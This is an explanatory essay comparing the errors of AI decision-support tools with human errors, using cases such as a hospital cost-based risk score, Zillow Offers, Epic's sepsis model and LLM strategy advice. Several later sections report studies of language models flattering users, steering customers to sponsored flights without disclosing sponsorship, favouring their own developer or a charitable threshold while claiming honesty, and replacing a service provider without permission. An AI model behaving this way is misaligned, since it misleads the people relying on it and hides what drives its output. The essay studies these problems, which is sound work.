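# Comparing the errors of AI decision-support tools with human errors in organisations

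## What decision-support tools do and what counts as an error

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, a forecast or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Banks use these tools for lending, employers for screening job applications, and hospitals for diagnosis. Meyer (2024) recounts in *Doing AI* that management scientists in the 1960s hoped mathematical methods might replace human decision-makers and their limitations, and that older support systems used rules that developers had drawn from experts. Newer tools learn from data. Both the tools and people deciding alone make mistakes, and an organisation has to define what counts as a mistake before it can compare them.

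### Advising and deciding

The same software can advise or decide, depending on how its output is used. Meyer describes both arrangements. In algorithmic trading, the system acts on its own output, perhaps with a person standing by in case something abnormal happens. In decision support, a person receives the output as information, and Meyer argues that the person needs other information too in order to contribute anything. He asks whether a human has made the decision at all when a bank employee decides on credit using the tool's output and has no independent information about the applicant, but he leaves the question open.

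Regulators have had to distinguish tools that support decisions from tools that make them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, human involvement counts as meaningful only if the person reviews the case before the decision takes effect, understands the system's limitations, and has the authority to change the result. Spot checks do not qualify because they leave some cases unreviewed. In the ICO's example of decision support, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. In its example of an automated decision, a system predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift without anyone reviewing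 it.

A tool may be making decisions even if the organisation calls it decision support. SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to banks, which decide on the loans. The Court of Justice of the European Union held, in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that the score itself is an automated decision where banks give it a determining role. For *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), the ICO talked to more than 30 employers and concluded that many of those that automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The regulator's *Key findings* from the same work add that some may believe they are using decision support when the tool is making the decisions. The employers came forward voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings do not show how common this is among employers generally.

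A wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it, so all of a tool's errors become the organisation's errors if staff approve everything, and almost none do if staff ignore the tool. Staff do sometimes ignore it: Meyer cites a review of clinical settings in which practitioners used the available decision support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, therefore separates three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and whether people decide better when they have it. A tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions, for instance because the judges routinely disregard it.

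### Scores and written advice

A predictive score is a number that a tool computes from recorded facts about a case to estimate how likely a future event is. For example, a bank may want to know whether a loan applicant will repay. The tool's developers collect records of past loans, including what the bank knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid. They fit many versions of a formula to those records and keep the one whose predictions come closest to what happened. The formula then gives a loan officer a probability for each new applicant, such as a 5% chance of default. Someone also has to choose a cut-off above which the bank treats an applicant as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that no data can settle where to set the cut-off, since a lower one raises more false alarms and a higher one misses more real cases.

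The formula can be simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, adds up points for nine factors. Its developers seem to have taken the weights from a standard statistical regression and rounded them to whole numbers. Most criminal risk instruments in use are of this older kind, according to the same review.

A language-model adviser, by contrast, gives a recommendation in prose, with reasons. For example, a purchasing manager might paste three suppliers' quotations into a prompt, describe what the company needs, and ask which supplier to choose. The model's developers trained it on very large amounts of text, but ordinarily not on the company's own record of which suppliers delivered on time, so there may be no single predicted event to check the advice against later. A fixed scoring formula always returns the same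 number for the same inputs, but a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so it may recommend a different supplier if the manager asks again. A small change in the prompt's wording can also change the recommendation.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of what someone knows and come with warning signs. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Language models, on their account, err at scattered and seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they are wrong. A company that wants help with a business problem therefore has to check both that the model grasps what makes a product profitable and that it "won't forget what money is". The essay dates from January 2025, describes the models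 of that time and gives no error counts. Schneier and Sanders also concede that the contrast is only partial, since people too change their answers when a pollster rephrases the question. An organisation can measure whether a particular model's mistakes really are scattered.

### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

To compare AI tools with people, we can define an error as a recommendation or decision that serves the organisation's stated objective worse than another option available on the same information. The objective, options and information in this definition match the three things on which Ronald Howard, who coined the term "decision analysis" in 1964, based every decision. *The Clarity Test*, by the consultancy SDG, gives these as what we want, what we can do and what we know. Both definitions deliberately leave out the outcome of the decision.

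Suppose a bank earns £1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £10,000 on one that the borrower does not. At a 5% chance of default, lending earns £450 on average. At 12% it loses £320, and the break-even point is about 9%. If the 5% applicant defaults, the bank has had bad luck but made no error in lending to her. Lending to the 12% applicant is an error even if he repays in full.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, although 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on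 average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The sample was small, and each student rated both versions. A preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), recruited 692 people online, did not have them rate both versions, and found the effect again. A manager who counts errors by reviewing the cases that ended badly will therefore often count bad luck as error, and will miss bad decisions that turned out well.

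Outcomes are still evidence when there are enough of them. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a decider can learn the true probabilities from a run of similar cases. If a tool gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of defaulting and 120 default rather than the expected 50 or so, the estimates were probably wrong, unless something like a recession hit all the borrowers at once. Statisticians call a tool well calibrated when outcomes occur about as often as it predicts. Outcomes also help when nobody can reconstruct what the decider knew, but they are a poor substitute for that information.

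People and tools rarely have the same information. In the courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, the risk formula receives recorded facts such as age and prior offences. The judge has those facts and also sees the defendant, which can help if the defendant expresses remorse, or mislead if a tired judge is swayed by an irrelevant impression. Similarly, a loan officer may hear from an applicant that her employer is about to close. A favourable score from the tool was not an error on the data it received, but an officer who approved the loan despite the news probably made one. An organisation can give the tool and the person an identical file to test how well each uses the same facts, or leave each with its usual information to test how each would perform in practice. Both comparisons are fair, and a tool can do better than the person in one and worse in the other.

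What counts as an error also depends on the objective. Meyer argues that a tool's value lies in its benefit to the organisation and its stakeholders, but developers usually judge it by how well its output matches some recorded "ground truth". A tool that perfectly predicts which recruits will stay longest still makes errors if the company wanted the recruits who would do the best work.

### What "systematic" can mean

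People often say that software errs systematically and staff err at random. "Systematically" can mean three different things here. First, the errors may lean one way on average, as when an insurer's claims tool tends to propose paying too much. This average error is called bias. Second, the same case may get the same wrong answer every time somebody submits it. The average error across repeated judgments of a single case is case-level bias, and the variation among those judgments, which ought to be identical, is noise. A standard formula combines bias and noise into overall error. Third, two or more people or tools may err on the same cases more often than chance would produce, which is called error correlation.

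These can easily differ. In the invented example below, two tools and a clerk each propose payouts on five insurance claims twice, the second time without reference to the first. Each entry is the error in pounds, which is the proposed payout minus the right one.

| Claim | Tool A | Tool B | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +200, +200 | +200, −200 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | −200, −200 | −200, +200 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +200, 0 |
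| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, +200 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +100, +300 |
| Average error | 0 | 0 | +80 |
| Payouts exactly right | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Only the clerk is biased, overpaying by £80 on average. But she never puts the same wrong figure on a claim twice, and she correctly assesses the two claims that the software gets wrong.

Tool A has no bias, because its overpayment on claim 1 cancels its underpayment on claim 2. It repeats both mistakes exactly on the second run, so rerunning it does not reveal them. Tool B also has no bias, but its mistakes do not repeat, and averaging its two runs gives the right answer on every claim. However, it goes wrong on exactly the same claims as Tool A, which makes it a misleading second opinion. A manager who checked Tool A against Tool B's first run would find that they agreed on all five claims, whereas the clerk would have disagreed with Tool A on claims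 1 and 2.

Each sense of "error" needs its own measurement. To find a bias, an organisation needs the right answers for many different cases and one judgment of each. To find out whether mistakes repeat, it has to give the same case to the same decider again. This is easy with software but harder with people, who remember their earlier answers. Many of the students in Baron and Hershey's study said they had simply repeated their earlier rating. To measure error correlation, the organisation needs two deciders to judge the same cases, and five claims are too few to tell shared errors from coincidence.

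A repeated error matters more in a tool than in any one clerk because the tool handles more cases. In another part of its draft guidance, *What is ADM?*, the ICO says that automation reduces the variability among human decision-makers, but that an error in an automated process, such as out-of-date data, can spread quickly to large numbers of people.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the comparison

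All three deciders in the table were right 60% of the time. The same difficulty arises in real comparisons at higher accuracy. Suppose a recruiter and a screening tool each judge 100 applicants and get 90 right. The tool's ten errors may all be good candidates turned away, while the recruiter turns away five good candidates and lets through five bad ones. If they judged the same 100 files again, the tool might repeat its ten errors while the recruiter made ten new ones. The overlap between their errors can also range from none to all ten. If the errors were independent, both would misjudge about one applicant in the hundred.

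A simple count of agreement would hide most of that last difference. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two deciders who are each right 95% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on at least 90% of cases, even if they never share an error. For the recruiter and the tool, the minimum is 80%, which looks like broad agreement even though they may share no mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people with image-recognition software and proposed counting how often two deciders are right or wrong together, then subtracting the rate expected from their accuracies alone. Researchers still define the measure this way, for instance in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026).

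A tool can also change how people err without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared a design built around recommendations with one built around hypotheses in an online experiment with 290 participants. Performance was identical, but the recommendations lowered how much evidence participants needed before reaching a judgment, and their errors shifted accordingly. Experts were as susceptible as novices. This effect differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. A test that recorded only the share of correct answers would not have detected it.

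Accuracy can be misleading when the event being predicted is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a population in which fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. A fraud tool that flags no claims would be just as accurate at an insurer where fraud is equally rare, but it would be worthless. An organisation needs an error profile for each decider: how often it errs, in which direction, on which cases, how repeatably and with what consequences.

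## How recommendations depart from an organisation's interests

An error profile counts departures from an objective, so a comparison has to start with a written objective. "Hire good people" is too vague to count errors against. One standard is the clarity test, from which SDG's article takes its name. It uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every past and future fact but will not interpret anything. A description passes if the clairvoyant could apply it without asking what it means. He would have to ask what a "good" recruit is, but he could say whether a recruit still works for the company a year after joining and has met her sales target in three out of four quarters.

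Most decisions serve several aims, so the statement also has to specify how much of one aim the organisation would give up for another. Suppose a manufacturer estimates that each day of late delivery costs it £2,000 in idle machinery. A supplier that quotes £10,000 less but delivers a week later on average then costs £4,000 more overall. Without the £2,000 figure, managers could defend both a buyer's choice of the cheaper supplier and a tool's choice of the more punctual one. Managers should settle such figures before they see any recommendations, or they may adjust the objective to fit advice they already like.

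Even then, the tool may be working towards something else, often because nobody has data on the thing that the organisation wrote down.

### Health costs in place of health needs

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing help and easier access to appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use risk scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score at a large teaching hospital, using records of about 43,500 White and 6,100 Black patients. The hospital automatically flagged patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme.

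The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a tool predicts in place of what the organisation wants to know. Cost is a tempting proxy for health needs because insurers record every bill and sick people generally cost more than healthy ones. The tool also predicted cost well, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

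However, the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. At this hospital, the difference was about $1,800 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Because the tool scored patients on predicted costs, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic flagging, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of the flagged group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The tool did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data could not have helped. A more accurate forecast of costs could not have helped either, because the spending itself was unequal.

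The researchers then trained new versions on the same records, changing only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The tool's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

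The programme is presumably meant for the patients who would benefit most from extra nursing, and a count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for that benefit. A hospital would need something like a trial to find out who those patients are. The hospital also could not rely on staff to catch the error, because doctors had the final say on enrolment and corrected only a small part of the gap.

### House prices that only some sellers accept

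An organisation can lose money by following a tool that predicts the right quantity, with no bias on average, if other people decide which of the tool's recommendations take effect. Suppose a company uses a tool to value many houses that are each worth £300,000. The estimates are £20,000 too low for a third of the houses, correct for another third, and £20,000 too high for the rest. The company offers each owner the estimated price, and the owners, who know what their houses are worth, accept any offer at or above that value. The owners with low offers refuse. The company buys the other two-thirds of the houses and overpays by £10,000 on average, although the tool's average error across all the houses is zero. Economists call this adverse selection.

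Managers can make the overpayment worse by adding £10,000 to every offer in the hope of buying more houses. The same two-thirds of owners accept, and the average overpayment doubles to £20,000. In practice, some owners will accept less than their house is worth in return for a quick sale, and companies that buy houses this way depend on these owners.

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. It used Zillow's valuation software to help price the houses. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying segment lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

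People disagree about how far the algorithm was to blame. Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, said that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected. Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that the company had fallen behind its target for purchases and that executives had responded by offering more for houses than the algorithm and the company's own analysts had estimated they were worth. Shareholders who sued Zillow similarly alleged that it added blanket increases to the algorithm's prices while telling investors that better pricing models explained its growth.

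Opendoor, a rival that bought houses in much the same way, had no comparable write-down that autumn, which suggests that the market alone does not explain Zillow's loss. But Opendoor wrote down $573 million in a single quarter a year later, when prices were falling, so the business was risky under other managers too. Zillow's published results do not give the algorithm's estimate, the offer and the resale price for each house, which we would need to divide the loss between the software and the managers.

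Testing a valuation tool on a random sample of houses will not show how large its errors are on the deals that go through, so an organisation has to measure those errors separately. The same applies to a purchasing tool that estimates what a job should cost and recommends the lowest bid, since the lowest bidder is often the one who has underestimated the work.

### The same strategy for every company

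A language-model adviser usually has no single quantity to predict, so its advice can depart from the organisation's interests without anyone having chosen a bad proxy. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested this for business strategy. They put seven choices to seven language models:

- explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths
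- centralise or decentralise
- plan for the short term or the long term
- compete with other firms or collaborate
- innovate radically or incrementally
- differentiate the product or sell a commodity at low cost
- automate jobs or use technology to augment the people in them

The researchers ran about 15,000 simulations with models including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Fortune). In each one, they described a company and asked the model to pick one of two options. They varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the prompt, for instance by asking for pros and cons first.

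Almost every model advised almost every company to differentiate, augment its workers and think long term, which suggests that the advice depended little on the company. According to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the research, the models clearly disagreed only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT tended to favour exploring. Better prompts had little effect, and detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly. When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options, which strategy scholars regard as risky because it leaves a company without clear priorities.

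Romasanta and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which words like "augmentation" appear in positive contexts and words like "commodity" do not. That is plausible, but the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, could have produced the same results.

Uniform advice is sometimes right. If differentiating is better for 70 companies out of 100, a model that always recommends it is right for those 70 and wrong for the 30 that should compete on cost. Asking again will not help the 30, because the model will repeat its advice. The experiment shows that the models respond weakly to context, but not how often their advice is mistaken. Measuring that would require knowing which option suited each company, which is rarely clear in strategy, even in hindsight.

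It is also uncertain how much worse this is than human advice. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, compares the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" who repeats what is popular. If so, a company that replaces a junior consultant with a chatbot loses little. But it could have hired a second consultant with different views, whereas a second model would probably have given the same answer. The researchers suggest asking the model to make the strongest case for the less fashionable option, which would give managers more to consider and leave the decision to them.

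### Advice that agrees with the person asking

Language models tend to agree with their users and praise their ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly and so use approval as a proxy for good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that its changes had probably weakened the part of training that limited sycophancy.

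A recommendation can also depart from an organisation's interests because the person asking for it has different interests. Suppose a regional manager wants to open a new branch and asks a language model to help him make the case. The company wants to know whether the branch would be profitable. A model that writes a persuasive case has done what the manager asked, and may not have said anything false, but it has put his interests ahead of the company's. Unless someone tells the model what the company wants, it has only the manager's request to work from.

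Experiments have produced different results on how much sycophancy distorts decisions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people read about a quarrel and then saw either an AI response that affirmed the user's behaviour or one that matched most people's view of that behaviour. The affirming responses made people less inclined to put things right. The quarrels were personal, but a manager might well ask a chatbot whether he handled a dispute with a colleague properly.

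*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result, based on 1,500 participants and 30 decisions from economics and the social sciences. On average, AI advice moved people away from the option they had initially leaned towards. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy. The vast majority of the experts surveyed for the paper made incorrect predictions. Conlon and Schwardmann add that leading models are about as sycophantic as the one in their baseline condition and are not getting worse.

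This is the better evidence on decisions in general because it covers so many, but it applies less clearly to the regional manager. The participants presumably wanted to choose well, so good information could change their minds, whereas the manager already knows what he wants and can keep asking for changes until the draft supports it. An experiment closer to his situation would pay participants for getting a proposal approved and pay the organisation according to the proposal's results.

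Organisations should also be wary of choosing a tool by how much their staff like it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated the AI's advice 3.72 on average and human advisers' advice 2.63. Yet neither kind of advice changed what people did when money was at stake or left them significantly more confident in their decision than people who received no advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise warns against evaluating AI assistants by user approval alone.

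### CVs written by language models

Applicants now use language models to write CVs, and employers use them to read CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common, removed the opening summary from each, and had several models write a new one from the rest of the CV. They then showed a model its own summary and a human-written one for the same candidate, and asked it to choose the stronger.

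The two summaries described the same person, so qualifications alone gave a screening tool no basis for choosing between them. Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, in case the models simply wrote better. After the adjustment, the five larger models still chose their own summary more often than the human one, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, which means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Two of the smaller models showed much weaker preferences, of 28 and 12 points.

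As a second check, eighteen human judges compared summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models tested this way tended to choose their own summaries even where the judges preferred the human-written ones. The panel was small for a question of taste, but the result is consistent with that of the statistical adjustment.

Some of this "self-preference" may be a general preference for machine-written prose. When models chose between their own summaries and another model's, only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own, by 12 to 16 points after adjustment. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 showed little preference either way. The models' preference for their own writing therefore seems smaller and less consistent than their preference for machine-written prose in general. Either preference works against the employer, because it rewards a writing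 style that is weak evidence of how well someone will do the job.

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Each pool held ten CVs, five with human summaries and five with summaries by the screening model, competing for four interviews. Applicants who had used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields like sales and accounting. The two halves of the pool described the same five people, so only the prose differed. Real candidates differ in ways that matter more, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. It may still decide close cases, and would do so repeatedly if many employers used the same model.

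Simple fixes reduced the models' preference for their own writing. Telling the model to ignore who had written the CV lowered the preference from 82 points to 61 for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. A majority vote with two very small models, which had little preference for their own writing, lowered it to 30 for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama 3.3.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones show a related bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents (language models that can open and edit files) to grade a spreadsheet of answers. One model had written every answer, but the spreadsheet credited them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers credited to Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 than to those credited to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex favoured GPT-4o over Claude Opus 3 on one of two sets of answers. The agents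 mostly gave users no sign that the names had influenced the grades. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

### Sponsors and suppliers

A company may also use a tool whose operator has something to sell. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, encouraged but did not require the model to favour airlines that paid the site commission. When the customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or an otherwise similar one at little more than half the price.

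Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). They rarely lied about the flights, but they often didn't mention the sponsorship when they recommended a sponsored airline. GPT-5.1 left it out in 89% of such cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%.

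Every one of these recommendations is an error for an employer whose staff book through the site, although the tool is doing roughly what it should for the site. The written objective therefore has to specify which organisation's interests count, and a buyer should find out what instructions the supplier has already given the tool.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of which had not been in the original. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B, released in February and April 2026, recommended the sponsored flight in 81% and 73% of trials, so newer models can still have the problem. But when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average rate across the ten new models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The request takes about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words). It presumably works because a table puts the two prices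 side by side.

Errors in classifying the replies can distort the results of such a test. Maier and colleagues first found that the models recommended the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, but the language model they used to classify the replies was running out of space before it reached a verdict, so every reply was recorded as unclear.

Models can favour a supplier without being instructed to. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user said he was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The company's name should not affect the answer, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their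 reasoning, but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimate.

Some models took the question to be about the particular company's prospects, so Betley and colleagues also asked how likely it was that any company would build human-level AI from language models, mentioning a company only in passing. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic. However, many of the effects were small, and the results cannot be used to rank suppliers because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, which makes those models look worse than others. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) describes a similar bias in programming, where a model asked to work on a company's code may replace one provider's online service with another's without permission, and the company might not notice until it is billed.

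Other kinds of preference can also affect an estimate. Betley and colleagues asked models for their most accurate estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. They scored each model from 0, if the threshold had no effect on its estimates, to 1, if its estimates always fell on the charitable side. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. Claude models often revised their assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while insisting that the estimate was honest. Many companies need estimates that affect outcomes people care about, such as estimates of how many jobs a plan would cut.

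### Employees' own aims

Employees also have interests that differ from their organisation's. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied salespeople at a large software company whose commission scheme made a deal worth more to them in some quarters than in others. They offered customers bigger discounts in the quarters when closing a deal paid them most, which Larkin estimated cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. The salespeople were pursuing their commission, not making poor forecasts. The company had designed that commission as a proxy for its own profit, much as the hospital's tool used cost as a proxy.

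When people overrule a tool, they may be correcting its mistakes or following their own aims. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The firms wanted recruits who would stay, because turnover in these jobs is high and training is expensive. After the firms introduced the test, new recruits stayed about 15% longer.

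Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went without an offer. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Nor did the exceptions seem to bring in workers whose higher productivity made up for leaving early. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something valuable that the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better recruits.

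This is strong evidence that managers overruled the test too often for the firms' good. It does not show that every exception was a mistake, since the comparison is between averages, and it may not apply to jobs where an interview reveals more. It also does not explain why managers overruled the test. Some may have hired people they liked or wanted to work with, while others may have overrated their own judgment. Both would produce the same record of exceptions and early departures. The remedies differ, though, because better feedback might help overconfident managers but will do little to stop others from favouring people they like.

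Managers' private aims are likely to differ. One prefers former colleagues, another prefers people from his old university, and a third may follow the hiring test. A language model that favours machine-written CVs does so for every manager who uses it. However, the organisation can test the model on a thousand pairs of CVs in an afternoon and change its instructions the same day, which it cannot do with managers.

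### Telling a wrong objective from a wrong prediction

The remedy for a tool also depends on whether it predicts the wrong thing or predicts the right thing badly. More data and a better model can fix a bad prediction, but they only make a tool with the wrong objective better at pursuing it. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) that organisations write down the ideal target and the actual target of each tool side by side. With those written down, two checks on past cases usually settle the matter:

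1. Compare what the tool predicted with what happened, in the cases where the organisation acted on the prediction. A large or lopsided gap means that the prediction is wrong.
2. Pretend that the tool was perfect. Rank the same cases by the actual value of whatever it was predicting, and look at which ones come out on top. If the organisation would not have wanted those, the objective is wrong.

The hospital's tool passes the first check, because patients cost about what it predicted, but fails the second, because even a perfect list of the most expensive patients would have left out many of the sickest. Zillow's tool fails the first check, because the resale prices expected for the houses Zillow bought were too high, but passes the second, because a buyer who had known every future resale price would have done very well. If a tool fails both checks, the organisation should change the target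 before improving the forecast, because a more accurate forecast of the wrong target would not help.

With a language model, there may be no recorded prediction to check. The organisation can change a detail that its objective makes irrelevant, such as the supplier's name or the user's stated preference, and see whether the recommendation changes. It can also add a detail that should matter, such as that the company will run out of cash in three months, and see whether the model still advises thinking long term. If the model fails either test, the organisation can paste its written objective into the prompt and ask again. If that corrects the advice, the model probably had the wrong objective. If not, asking the model to forecast the result of each option will show whether wrong forecasts are the cause.

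An organisation can ask a manager the same question by having him write down, before he hires anyone, how long he expects each applicant to stay. If he wrongly expects the yellow applicant to stay longer than the green one, his error is one of prediction. If he expects the green applicant to stay longer but hires the yellow one anyway, he either has different aims from the firm or knows something about the job that the firm's objective leaves out.

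## Choosing test cases and establishing the right answers

Once an organisation has written down its objective, it needs test cases and right answers to count errors against. Either choice can change whether people or the tool do better. Dressel and Farid reported that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as a statistical algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and found nearly the same result. But the algorithms did better than people on the three other datasets the researchers tried. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each prediction whether they had been right, which is closer to how courts work. The algorithms also did better than people when the researchers supplied more facts about each defendant.

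### Cases from the organisation's own work

The simplest fair test is to give staff and the tool the same files from a random sample of the organisation's recent cases. The cases should be newer than the tool's training data, or the tool may have learned the answers. For a language model, this rules out well-known published case studies. Someone also has to restore each file to what it contained when the decision was due, since a later note such as "referred to solicitors" reveals the answer.

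A random sample may contain hardly any of the rare cases that cost the most. If 2% of an insurer's claims are fraudulent, 200 random claims will include about four frauds. The insurer could instead test 100 known frauds and 100 honest claims, but it would then have to adjust the results to its real mix of claims. Suppose a tool misses 20% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. It errs on 12.5% of claims in the test but 5.3% in everyday work. However, 94% of its flags are correct in the test and only about 25% in everyday work, because honest claims are much more common there. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of medical tools, also warns that the balance of cases in a dataset strongly influences measures of accuracy.

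Staff should have their usual time and resources during the test. A claims handler who normally spends twenty minutes on a claim and can phone the garage will make mistakes in a two-minute test that she would not make at work. The tool needs only seconds either way, so the time limit makes it look better by comparison. But staff make fewer mistakes than usual in a quiet room or when they know someone is counting. Where the work allows it, the organisation can avoid both problems by mixing unmarked test cases into the ordinary queue.

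People who prepare a test set tend to drop claims with missing pages, correct misspelt names and replace bad scans. A tool that handles these flaws poorly will then do well in the test but badly in its first week of use.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, released a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and checked the tool on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

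*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis tool on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63. The tool raised alerts for 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight alerts was for a patient who had sepsis. The alerts were most likely to help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and the tool flagged only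 183 of them.

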